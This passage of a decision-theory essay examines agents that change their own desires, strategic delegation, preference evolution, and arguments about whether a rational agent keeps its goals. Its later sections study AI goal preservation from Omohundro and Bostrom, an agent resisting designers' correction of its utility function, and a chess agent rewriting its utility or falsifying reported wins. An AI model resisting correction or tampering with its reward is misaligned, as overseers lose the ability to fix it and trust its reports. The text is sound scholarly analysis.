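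Letting people commit themselves in small steps might reduce the danger. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (2025) defines a game in which players publicly promise payments that depend on how everyone acts, or promise to destroy some of their own gains. These promises change their incentives, though not their basic desires. At each step, players can promise only a limited amount for any outcome, and after seeing one another's promises they can make more if they all agree. Each player can respond to a small commitment before anyone makes a large one, which A and B can't do with their pills.

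### Offers and threats made in order to change someone

The owner in the first marble case offered five marbles to a man who would otherwise get none. Suppose being able to stop guarding the rest is worth ten marbles to the owner. The man would change his desires for one marble, and an owner who can see this has no reason to offer more. The man's readiness to change gets him a marble he wouldn't otherwise have had, but it also lets the owner offer only one.

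He might first take a different pill, which makes him refuse any offer below nine. If the owner sees this, nine is still worth paying. But the owner could take a pill too, and refuse to pay more than one. If both do this, there is no deal, and they are back in the game that A and B played. The philosopher Peter Danielson raised this worry about MacIntosh's proposal: players might keep strengthening their preferences to get more in return for giving way. MacIntosh replies that in the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents have an interest in coordinating their preferences and none in trumping each other's. That is true of the Prisoner's Dilemma, but the man and the owner both want a deal and disagree about the price.

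Threats are worse. Suppose a bully threatens to do someone 10 units of harm unless she comes to want to serve him, and that this change would be 4 units of harm by her present desires. Once he has made the threat, she should change, since 4 is less than 10. But if he can foresee this, her readiness to change is his reason for threatening her. If he can foresee that she would refuse, and carrying out the threat would leave him worse off, he has no reason to make it. Some bullies will make the threat and carry it out anyway, by mistake or out of malice. If the chance of that is *p*, she can expect 10*p* units of harm if she is someone who refuses. That is better than being certain to face the threat and give in, as long as *p* is below 40 per cent.

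So a readiness to change one's desires for a reward, or to avoid a penalty, does invite other people to create rewards and penalties. The standard theory can account for this, because the agent may have reason to change that readiness too. She could come to want never to change her desires in response to a penalty that someone created in order to change them. This wouldn't stop N from taking its pill, because N's rival would much prefer that N had no desire to retaliate. There is also no reason to refuse the billionaire, who tries to influence someone's mind by offering a million dollars rather than threatening a penalty.

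MacIntosh's *Categorically Rational Preferences and the Structure of Morality* (1998) argues that agents who started with permissible preferences and chose rationally would never acquire "bullying" or "self-enslaving" ones. A permissible preference must, among other things, be possible to satisfy, and a group's preferences must be possible to satisfy together. Two people who each want the other always to give way can't both get what they want, so this requirement seems to rule out the result in which A and B both take the pill. But if A wants B to give way and B has come to want the same, both can get what they want, so that pair of preferences would have to be ruled out for some other reason.

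### Managers who want something other than profit

A firm's owner can hire a manager with different desires and get the benefits of those desires without adopting them. Economists call this strategic delegation. The owner still wants profit and the manager acts on what he already wants, so the dispute about acting on altered desires doesn't arise. The remaining question is whether hiring such a manager increases the owner's profit.

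Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, consider two competing firms. First, the owners simultaneously choose how to pay their managers. Then the managers, who know each other's contracts, compete. Each contract makes the manager want to maximise

α × profit + (1 − α) × sales revenue.

If α is 1, the manager wants only profit. If α is below 1, he also wants sales for their own sake and acts as if production were cheaper than it is.

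When firms compete by choosing how much to produce, each owner wants a manager who cares about sales, because the rival manager will expect that manager to produce a lot and will produce less to keep the price from falling too far. Suppose the price is 40 minus the total amount produced, and each unit costs 10 to make. By the model's formulas, both owners choose an α of 0.4. The table shows the profits under this contract and under a pure profit contract, with firm 1's profit listed first.

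| | Manager 2 wants only profit | Manager 2 also wants sales |
|---|---|---|
| Manager 1 wants only profit | 100, 100 | 64, 112 |
| Manager 1 also wants sales | 112, 64 | 72, 72 |

An owner earns more with the manager who also wants sales, whatever contract the other owner chooses. So both hire such a manager, and each earns 72 when they could have earned 100. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both owners lose by choosing desires that would have benefited either of them alone. Their customers gain, because the price falls from 20 to 16.

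If the firms sell slightly different products and compete on price, the result is reversed. A manager who is reluctant to pursue sales charges more, and his rival responds by charging more too. Owners therefore set α above 1, which penalises sales. Suppose each firm sells 43 units, minus twice its own price, plus its rival's price, and each unit again costs 10. Both owners then choose an α of 1.15, the price rises from 21 to 22, and each firm's profit rises from 242 to 252. Sklivas (1987), in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, found the same contrast between the two kinds of competition.

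Whether both sides gain or lose depends on how each responds to the other. When firms choose quantities, one firm's aggression makes its rival back down, as in the coconut case, so each owner wants an aggressive manager and both owners end up worse off. When firms choose prices, one firm's restraint encourages the other's, as with Tanya and Cinque, and both owners gain.

These results assume linear demand, and contracts that depend only on the firm's own profit and sales. Fershtman and Judd also assume that the owners are unsure about demand or costs when they write the contracts. Without this uncertainty, an owner could order the manager to produce a fixed amount. Like a threat-ignorer, a manager with such orders wouldn't respond to a rival's aggression, so the other owner would gain nothing by hiring an aggressive manager, and the ordinary result, with profits of 100 each, would also be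 an equilibrium. As the number of firms grows, α approaches 1, so managers come closer to wanting only profit. A monopolist's manager should also want only profit, because there is no rival to influence.

### Desires that spread because they pay

Useful desires can become common without anyone choosing them. In evolutionary models of preferences, people act on the desires they have, and desires that earn their owners higher payoffs spread by inheritance or imitation. Payoffs determine which desires are selected in these models, as an agent's original desires do in the pill cases.

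Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, prove that this process generally doesn't leave only people who want the payoffs themselves. They add a bias, such as altruism or concern for status, to what a player wants. The bias can be positive, negative or zero, and a player with zero bias wants only the payoff. A bias affects its owner's payoff directly, by changing what the owner does, and indirectly, by changing what others do in response. A player with zero bias is already making the best choice, so a very small bias does almost no direct harm, and its indirect effect is usually larger.

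Suppose one owner in the first pair of firms lowers α from 1 to 0.9. If the rival's output stayed the same, the owner's profit would fall from 100 to 99.75. But the rival cuts output, so the owner's profit rises to about 103.

Heifetz and colleagues show that in almost every game of the kind they study, and for almost every type of bias, some amount of bias benefits a player whose opponent has none. They conclude that a population will not converge on caring only about payoffs, under any well-behaved process in which types with higher payoffs spread. The proof assumes smooth payoffs, continuous actions, equilibria in which players don't randomise, and preferences that others can observe. They give an example with the same result when players observe each other's preferences imperfectly, but no general theorem.

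The theorem doesn't show that the surviving desires are good for the population. In some games a little altruism benefits a player and a little spite harms them, and in others the reverse is true. The theorem also doesn't cover the Prisoner's Dilemma or the game between A and B, because each offers only two actions and a slight bias wouldn't change which one a player chose.

In *Evolution of Preferences*, Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya (2007) study symmetric two-player games with a limited number of actions, and let players have any preferences over the outcomes. If players can observe each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient, meaning that the two players couldn't both do better by adopting some other common strategy. If they can't observe them, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the game with its real payoffs, and every strict equilibrium, in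 which anyone who deviated alone would do worse, is stable.

The first result comes from what the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* describes as a "secret handshake", an idea that goes back to a 1990 paper by Robson. Suppose everyone in a population defects and gets 1. A few newcomers arrive who cooperate with each other and defect against everyone else. They get 1 from the original population but 2 from each other, so they do better on average and spread. They behave much like people with MacIntosh's ranking. If nobody can see anyone else's preferences, the newcomers can't recognize each other, and defection survives.

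Even unreliable observation can make a difference. Suppose a newcomer recognises another with probability *s*, cooperates if she does, and otherwise defects. If only one of them recognises the other, she is cheated, but the two still get 1.5 on average. Across all their meetings, newcomers earn an average of 1 + *s* from each other, which is more than 1 whenever *s* is above 0. Dekel and colleagues found that inefficient strict equilibria can become unstable in this way even if players only rarely see each other's preferences.

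Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, shows that this depends on players seeing one another's preferences clearly when they see them at all. If the signal of another player's preferences is almost uninformative, all strict equilibria remain stable, however often players receive it. While cooperative newcomers are rare, almost everyone who looks slightly like one is a defector, so a newcomer who cooperated on such weak evidence would usually be cheated. For agents choosing their desires, an occasional clear view of what others want may therefore be more useful than a constant vague impression.

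These models usually assume that players do whatever best serves their preferences, given what they believe about each other. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that agents might instead commit themselves to a particular action regardless of what they believe. If they can, they have an alternative to changing their desires, and having preferences that take account of others is no longer the only stable strategy.

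More recent work examines which desires would spread under other conditions. *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (2025) finds that evolving preferences can generically lead to cooperation in every class of one-shot game with two strategies, because they make cooperating a rational response. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) models people who can choose whom to interact with. The preferences that can prevail there support efficient cooperation but also protect their owners from exploitation, so they are neither purely selfish nor purely concerned with efficiency. When people lack full information about each other, only the parochial version of these preferences keeps its advantage. This version combines efficiency with a kind of selfishness on behalf of one's group and gives people a stronger incentive to seek out their own kind.

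Useful desires can also undermine the conditions that made them useful. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) models a population in which the share of conditional cooperators grows or shrinks according to what they earn. It concludes that moral AI creates selection pressure against the preferences that make it valuable. When some equilibria favour the cooperators and others favour the rest of the population, the model doesn't determine which group will grow.

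## Is it ever irrational to give up a goal?

Suppose someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He doesn't want anyone to die, and he can foresee that he would kill people if he took it, so he refuses. It makes no difference to him that he would later be pleased with the results. The one per cent pills tempted him because each changed him so little, whereas this single pill would turn him against what he cares about most.

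Gandhi's refusal illustrates a general argument about artificial agents. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) traces the argument to a 2008 paper by Steve Omohundro, who argued that any sufficiently intelligent system will have a drive to preserve its goals. An agent is more likely to achieve a goal if its future self is still working towards it, so the agent has a reason to avoid anything that would change the goal.

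The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a similar argument in 2014, which J. Dmitri Gallow sets out and tests in *Instrumental Divergence*. Bostrom holds that an intelligent agent could want almost anything, such as calculating the digits of pi or making paperclips. Whatever it wants, he argues, things like staying alive, acquiring resources and keeping its present desires will probably help. He calls this the instrumental convergence thesis. The argument doesn't depend on the agent's goals being good or on the agent being attached to them.

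Something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Gallow's example is being a billionaire, which would help with many aims, but trying to become one would take too much time and would probably fail. Similarly, an agent might do little to protect a goal if protecting it would take a lot of resources and the goal faces little threat.

Agents also usually have more than one goal. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that survival may help an agent achieve one of its goals without helping it achieve its goals as a whole. Similarly, keeping a goal may help an agent achieve that goal but not its goals as a whole. A commenter on the forum post *To what degree do we have goals* would refuse to press a button that removed the desire for peace on earth, but would press one that removed a desire for heroin and consider the problem solved. Keeping the desire for heroin would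 make the commenter more likely to get heroin, but probably at the expense of nearly everything else they want.

Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument also needs an account of what it is to promote a goal. If promoting a goal means making the agent more likely to achieve it, then keeping a goal usually promotes it. Even philosophers who deny that a rational agent has to keep its goals can accept this.

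### Ronya and the cake

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argue that an agent who gives up a goal doesn't, by doing so, fail to take any means that the goal requires. In one of their examples, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers her some. On Monday night she considers whether to keep this goal and decides to give it up. On Tuesday a friend offers her cake and she declines.

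Ronya had the goal of eating cake on Monday, when nobody was offering her any. By the time she turned cake down on Tuesday, eating it was no longer her goal. The timing problem is that she never had the goal while she was failing to achieve it.

The argument relies on a distinction between means-rationality (adopting suitable means to one's ends) and ends-rationality (choosing one's ends for reasons). Ronya may have had a good reason to go on wanting cake, in which case she made a mistake about ends. Gandhi may have a moral reason to go on hating murder. But Bostrom's argument is meant to apply to agents with any goal, whether or not there is a reason to have it, so it can appeal only to means-rationality. Southan and colleagues conclude that Bostrom's argument fails, because means-rationality doesn't forbid agents to abandon their goals. They don't predict that agents will do so, and they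 accept that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it.

The obvious reply is that Ronya made her decision on Monday, when she still had the goal. Another of their examples, slightly simplified, makes the reply clearer. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a certain button on the first day, she will lose this goal overnight and never finish the wall. She knows this but doesn't press the button.

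If Marian had instead thrown away the paint on the first evening, she would have been irrational that evening, even though the wall wasn't due to be finished until the next day. She needs to press the button to finish the wall, just as she needs the paint. When she decides not to press it, she wants the wall to be blue and knows that her decision will prevent this.

Southan, Ward and Semler answer that losing a goal is different from losing the paint. If Marian lost the paint, she would wake up with a goal she couldn't achieve, whereas if she lost the goal, she would no longer have a goal to fail at. On their view, an agent can be means-rational even if it sets itself up to fail at a goal, as long as it will no longer have the goal when the failure happens.

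This would permit too much. In MacIntosh's life insurance example, a woman wants her children to have enough money after she dies, and paying the premium is the only way to ensure it. If they end up poor, she will already be dead and have no goals, so the exception would let her drop the policy today without making any mistake about means. Limiting the exception to agents who abandon their goals, and excluding those who die, would not fit the reason given for it, which is that the failure comes after the goal has gone. That is true of the woman as well.

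The timing argument also counts failures and ignores successes. If only avoiding failure mattered, the safest course would be to want nothing. If Ronya keeps her goal on Monday, she can expect to eat one piece of cake that she wants, and if she drops it, she can expect to eat none. She fails at no goal she has at the time in either case, so counting only failures gives both options a score of 0. Counting successes gives 1 for keeping the goal and 0 for dropping it. Even the persistence theory, which counts only what an agent gets while still wanting it, therefore favours keeping the goal.

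Still, Ronya's decision seems harmless, while it would be a disaster if Gandhi took the pill. This is probably because most people want to eat cake in the future only if they will still want it then. If Ronya's desire was like that, then by giving it up she lost nothing she wanted on Monday. But Gandhi wants people to stay alive even if he stops caring about them. So Ronya's example seems convincing because of the kind of desire she has, and it would be much less convincing with a desire like Gandhi's.

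### Dropping the end instead of taking the means

People often give up goals without seeming irrational. Someone plans to run a marathon, learns that she would have to train for months, and decides not to run. She would be incoherent if she still intended to run, believed that running required training, and had no intention of training. She can avoid this incoherence either by deciding to train or by giving up the marathon.

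Philosophers call this a wide-scope requirement because it rules out a combination of attitudes but leaves open which of them the agent should change. Under a narrow-scope requirement, she would have to intend to train as long as she intends to run and believes she must train.

The wide-scope view supports the timing argument in Ronya's case but not in Marian's. On this view, dropping an end is a perfectly good way to be coherent. Ronya stops having the goal as soon as she decides to, so she never has the goal while rejecting a necessary means to it. But Marian goes on wanting a blue wall for the rest of the first day, after deciding not to press a button that she knows she has to press. The wide-scope requirement forbids that combination. She could have avoided it by giving up her goal when she made the decision, instead of waiting to lose it overnight.

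The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* distinguishes what it would be coherent for someone to do from what she has reason to do, and says we should expect the two to diverge at least sometimes. The runner has a reason to give up the marathon, because she cares more about how she spends those months. The wide-scope requirement doesn't distinguish her from Ronya, who has no such reason unless the story leaves something out.

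Under the standard theory of expected utility, giving up a goal can be irrational. The theory compares a person's options by the desires she has when she chooses. Suppose that on Monday Ronya wants to eat a cake on Tuesday, whether or not she will still want it then, and that nothing else is at stake. Giving up this goal leads to an outcome that she ranks lower on Monday, so it is irrational. But a runner who would have to train for months, and who dislikes the training more than she wants to run, is right to give up her goal.

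The dispute is partly about what means-rationality includes. If it only requires an agent's intentions to fit together, an agent can give up any goal as long as its remaining intentions are consistent. If it also requires an agent to choose what best serves its present desires, giving up a goal can be irrational, and that version of Omohundro and Bostrom's argument still holds. MacIntosh uses the second standard when he recommends the pill. Someone who rejected that standard to defend Ronya could no longer use MacIntosh's main argument for changing N's desires.

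How the goal is lost also matters. If Ronya took a pill to stop wanting cake, taking it would be an act, so expected utility would apply to it. There would be no act to criticise if she just lost interest in cake while brushing her teeth. The timing argument is much more plausible for this second kind of change, but an argument about whether agents should resist changing their goals also has to cover deliberate changes like taking the pill.

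One could also object that Ronya may have been irrational overall even if she was never irrational at any moment. Andreou (2023) discusses the philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum's view that someone can be irrational over a period without being irrational at any moment in it. For example, a man may want to write a book but put it off every day for something slightly more urgent. No single day's delay prevents him from writing it, but after ten years he still hasn't. Ronya's case is somewhat different, because she stops wanting cake, while the man wants to write the book the whole time.

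Haase objects that Tenenbaum's theory seems to make it instrumentally irrational to abandon all of one's particular ends. A defender of goal preservation would welcome this result but gain little from it, since an agent could avoid this irrationality by keeping one trivial goal and dropping everything else it cared about.

### Scoring the future by present or later goals

Everitt and his co-authors put Omohundro's argument into mathematical form and looked for the conditions under which it fails. They represent an agent's goals with a utility function, which gives a number to each possible course of events. At every step, the agent acts in the world and also chooses whether to keep its present utility function or adopt any other for the next step.

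They define three kinds of agent, which differ in how they work out the value of an act:

- A hedonistic agent scores each future step by the function it will have by then: E[u′(h) + γV(h)].
- An ignorant agent scores the future by its present function, but assumes that it will go on choosing acts as it does now, whatever function it adopts: E[u(h) + γV(h)].
- A realistic agent scores the future by its present function, and takes into account that a new function would change how it acts: E[u(h) + γV′(h)].

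Here h is everything that has happened up to and including the result of the act, and E is the expected value given the agent's beliefs. The agent's present function is u, and the one it adopts for the next step is u′. V is the value of everything after h if the agent goes on choosing as it does now, and V′ is that value if it chooses by the new function. Each is calculated by the same rule as the rest of its formula. The factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less.

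One example is an agent that plays chess by typing its moves. Its utility function gives it 1 for a win. The agent discovers a bug that lets it type a command instead of a move, and the command changes its utility function to give 1 whatever happens.

An example with invented numbers shows what each kind of agent would do. Suppose the agent plays an endless series of games, and each game counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, so the weights (1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on) add up to 10. The agent can use the command before the first game. It wins half its games when it cares about winning, and would win one in ten if it didn't.

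| | Keep the function | Change it to "always 1" |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic agent | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant agent | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic agent | 5 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent uses the command because the new function will count every game as a success. The ignorant agent is indifferent because it wrongly expects to win half its games either way. The realistic agent doesn't use the command because it sees that if it did, it would stop trying and win only one game in ten.

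Everitt and colleagues prove a general version of each result. For a hedonistic agent, no plan scores higher than adopting a utility function that always gives 1. An ignorant agent assigns the same value to two plans that differ only in which utility function it adopts, so it may damage itself by accident. A realistic agent that starts by choosing optimally will keep choosing optimally by its original utility function, however it modifies itself.

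The proof of the last result goes step by step. Suppose the agent is considering a new way of choosing that would do worse, by its original function, in some situation that has a chance of coming up next. Adopting it then has a lower expected value than keeping the old one, so an agent that is still choosing optimally won't adopt it. The same reasoning applies at every later step.

Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already proved that an agent judging by its present utility function wouldn't change it, assuming that the agent changes itself only when that is a strict improvement. The 2016 theorem drops this assumption and lets the agent break ties however it likes. It shows that a realistic agent goes on acting well by its original goal, but the agent may give up that goal when doing so makes no difference by the goal's own standard. If Gandhi knew that he would spend the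 rest of his life alone on an island, unable to harm anyone, his present desire to keep people alive would give him no reason to refuse the pill.

The realistic agent follows the standard theory. The hedonistic agent's reasoning resembles the lifetime theory, which counts how much the agent will want something when it happens. A hedonistic Gandhi would take the pill if killing would be easier for him to accomplish than peace. The two agents therefore disagree about which desires should be used to judge the outcome, rather than differing in how well they reason about means.

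Ronya doesn't give up cake in order to be more satisfied, so she isn't a hedonistic agent. But if she were a realistic agent with an unconditional desire for cake, she would have kept her goal. On Monday, she would have judged refusing cake on Tuesday by the utility function she had on Monday, and counted it as a loss.

Everitt and colleagues admit that the claim that realistic agents do well by their original function is nearly tautological. Whether this is good depends on the function. If an agent's designers gave it the wrong function and tried to correct the mistake, the agent would resist. If its function was supposed to change as it learned what was valuable, the agent would want to turn itself into one that no longer learned. A person who trusts her desires after a night's sleep more than her present ones can avoid these problems, but only if her present desires already include a wish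 to follow the later ones.

Keeping the function also doesn't guarantee that the agent will do what its designers intended. The theorem doesn't rule out the chess agent tampering with the chess program so that the program reports wins when the agent has lost. The agent would still have its original function, which rewards reported wins.

### How strong is the tendency to keep one's desires?

Whether the realistic agent should keep its goals depends on what those goals are. Even without knowing what an agent wants, we can ask how likely it is to keep its desires. Gallow answers this for an imaginary superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all the desires an agent could have.

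Gallow represents Sia's desires by giving each possible outcome a number, which is higher the better the outcome satisfies her. Gallow draws these numbers at random. Every outcome has the same expected number, and each number is as likely to fall a given distance above that expected value as below it. Learning how much Sia likes some outcomes gives no information about how much she likes the rest. Sia then chooses the option with the highest expected utility given her desires.

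In a single choice between any two acts, Sia is just as likely to prefer one as the other, so there is no general tendency to favour survival or resources. But a choice about whether to keep her desires also affects what she will choose later.

Suppose that Sia can keep her desires or change them, and will then choose between *a* and *b*. If she changes them, she will prefer *a*. Suppose first that she cares only about which one she gets. If she now prefers *b*, she should keep her desires, because otherwise she will choose *a*. If she now prefers *a*, she will get it either way, so it doesn't matter to her whether she changes her desires. She therefore has no reason to change them in either case.

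But Sia might also care about whether her desires change, and if her desires are drawn at random, she is as likely to like being changed as to dislike it. She can then bring about three outcomes: keeping her desires and getting *a*, keeping them and getting *b*, or changing them and getting *a*. If she keeps her desires, she can pick whichever of the first two she likes more, so she will change them only if she likes the third outcome best.

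Gallow concludes that Sia is more than 50 per cent likely to keep her desires. If all three numbers come from the same distribution, each outcome is equally likely to be her favourite, and she will keep her desires two times out of three. If the distributions differ in how spread out they are, the chance can be closer to 50 per cent, but it can't exceed 75 per cent. This upper limit follows from Gallow's result that each of three options has at least a one in four chance of being best.

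The tendency becomes stronger if keeping her desires leaves more options open. With *n* later options instead of two, and numbers from the same distribution, Sia would keep her desires with probability

*n*/(*n* + 1).

With nine options, this is 90 per cent. The calculation assumes that Sia would make one particular choice after her desires changed, and that she can predict it now. It also shows why Gallow finds a related tendency to make choices that leave more options for later. A later option can help satisfy Sia's present desires only if she still has those desires, or others that lead to the same choice, when the option arises.

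Gallow calls keeping one's desires the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. But Gallow knows of no natural way to assign probabilities to all the decisions Sia might face, so the figures don't show how likely she is in general to keep her desires. The figures depend on what changing her desires would lead to. They also describe what an observer should expect, not what Sia ought to do. In one third of cases she most wants to be altered, and in those cases it would be irrational for her to stay the same.

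### When the same standard favours giving up a goal

The theorem about realistic agents assumes that the rest of the world can't respond to changes the agent makes to itself. This assumption is reasonable for the chess agent, whose opponent sees only its moves. But it excludes all the main pill cases, because N's rival responds to what N wants, and the billionaire pays the man with the vial because a scanner detects his intention.

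The deterrence case shows why this assumption matters. The pill benefits N only by making an attack less likely. If the rival can't respond to N's desires, the pill loses that benefit and could only lead N to retaliate, which N doesn't want.

If the rival can see N's desires, a realistic N would take the pill, because it judges the future by its present hatred of harm. It correctly predicts that it would then retaliate if attacked, but the much smaller chance of an attack outweighs that risk. The same reasoning that leads the chess agent to protect its goal therefore leads N to change its own.

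In the same way, Gandhi could have reason to take the pill he refused. Suppose a tyrant will kill a hundred people unless Gandhi takes it, and that Gandhi would then kill one person before someone stopped him. If he wants as few people as possible to die, he should take it, at least if his readiness to give in wouldn't encourage more threats. If he also wants never to be a killer, he has to weigh that against the 99 lives. Neither desire gives him a reason to keep his present desires whatever the consequences.

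Giving up a goal can be useful even if nobody else notices. Gallow imagines that Sia wants only to press the button on her left as many times as possible. Pressing it will make her want only to press the button on her right, and pressing that one will make her want to press the left one again. If she avoided the left button to keep her desire to press it, she would never get what she wants.

MacIntosh's self-maximising test is whether any other set of desires would serve an agent's present ones better. Usually none would, and an agent that then gave up its goal for nothing in return would be irrational by the standard theory. In a paradoxical choice situation, another set would serve them better, so an agent that refused to give up its goal would be irrational for the same reason.
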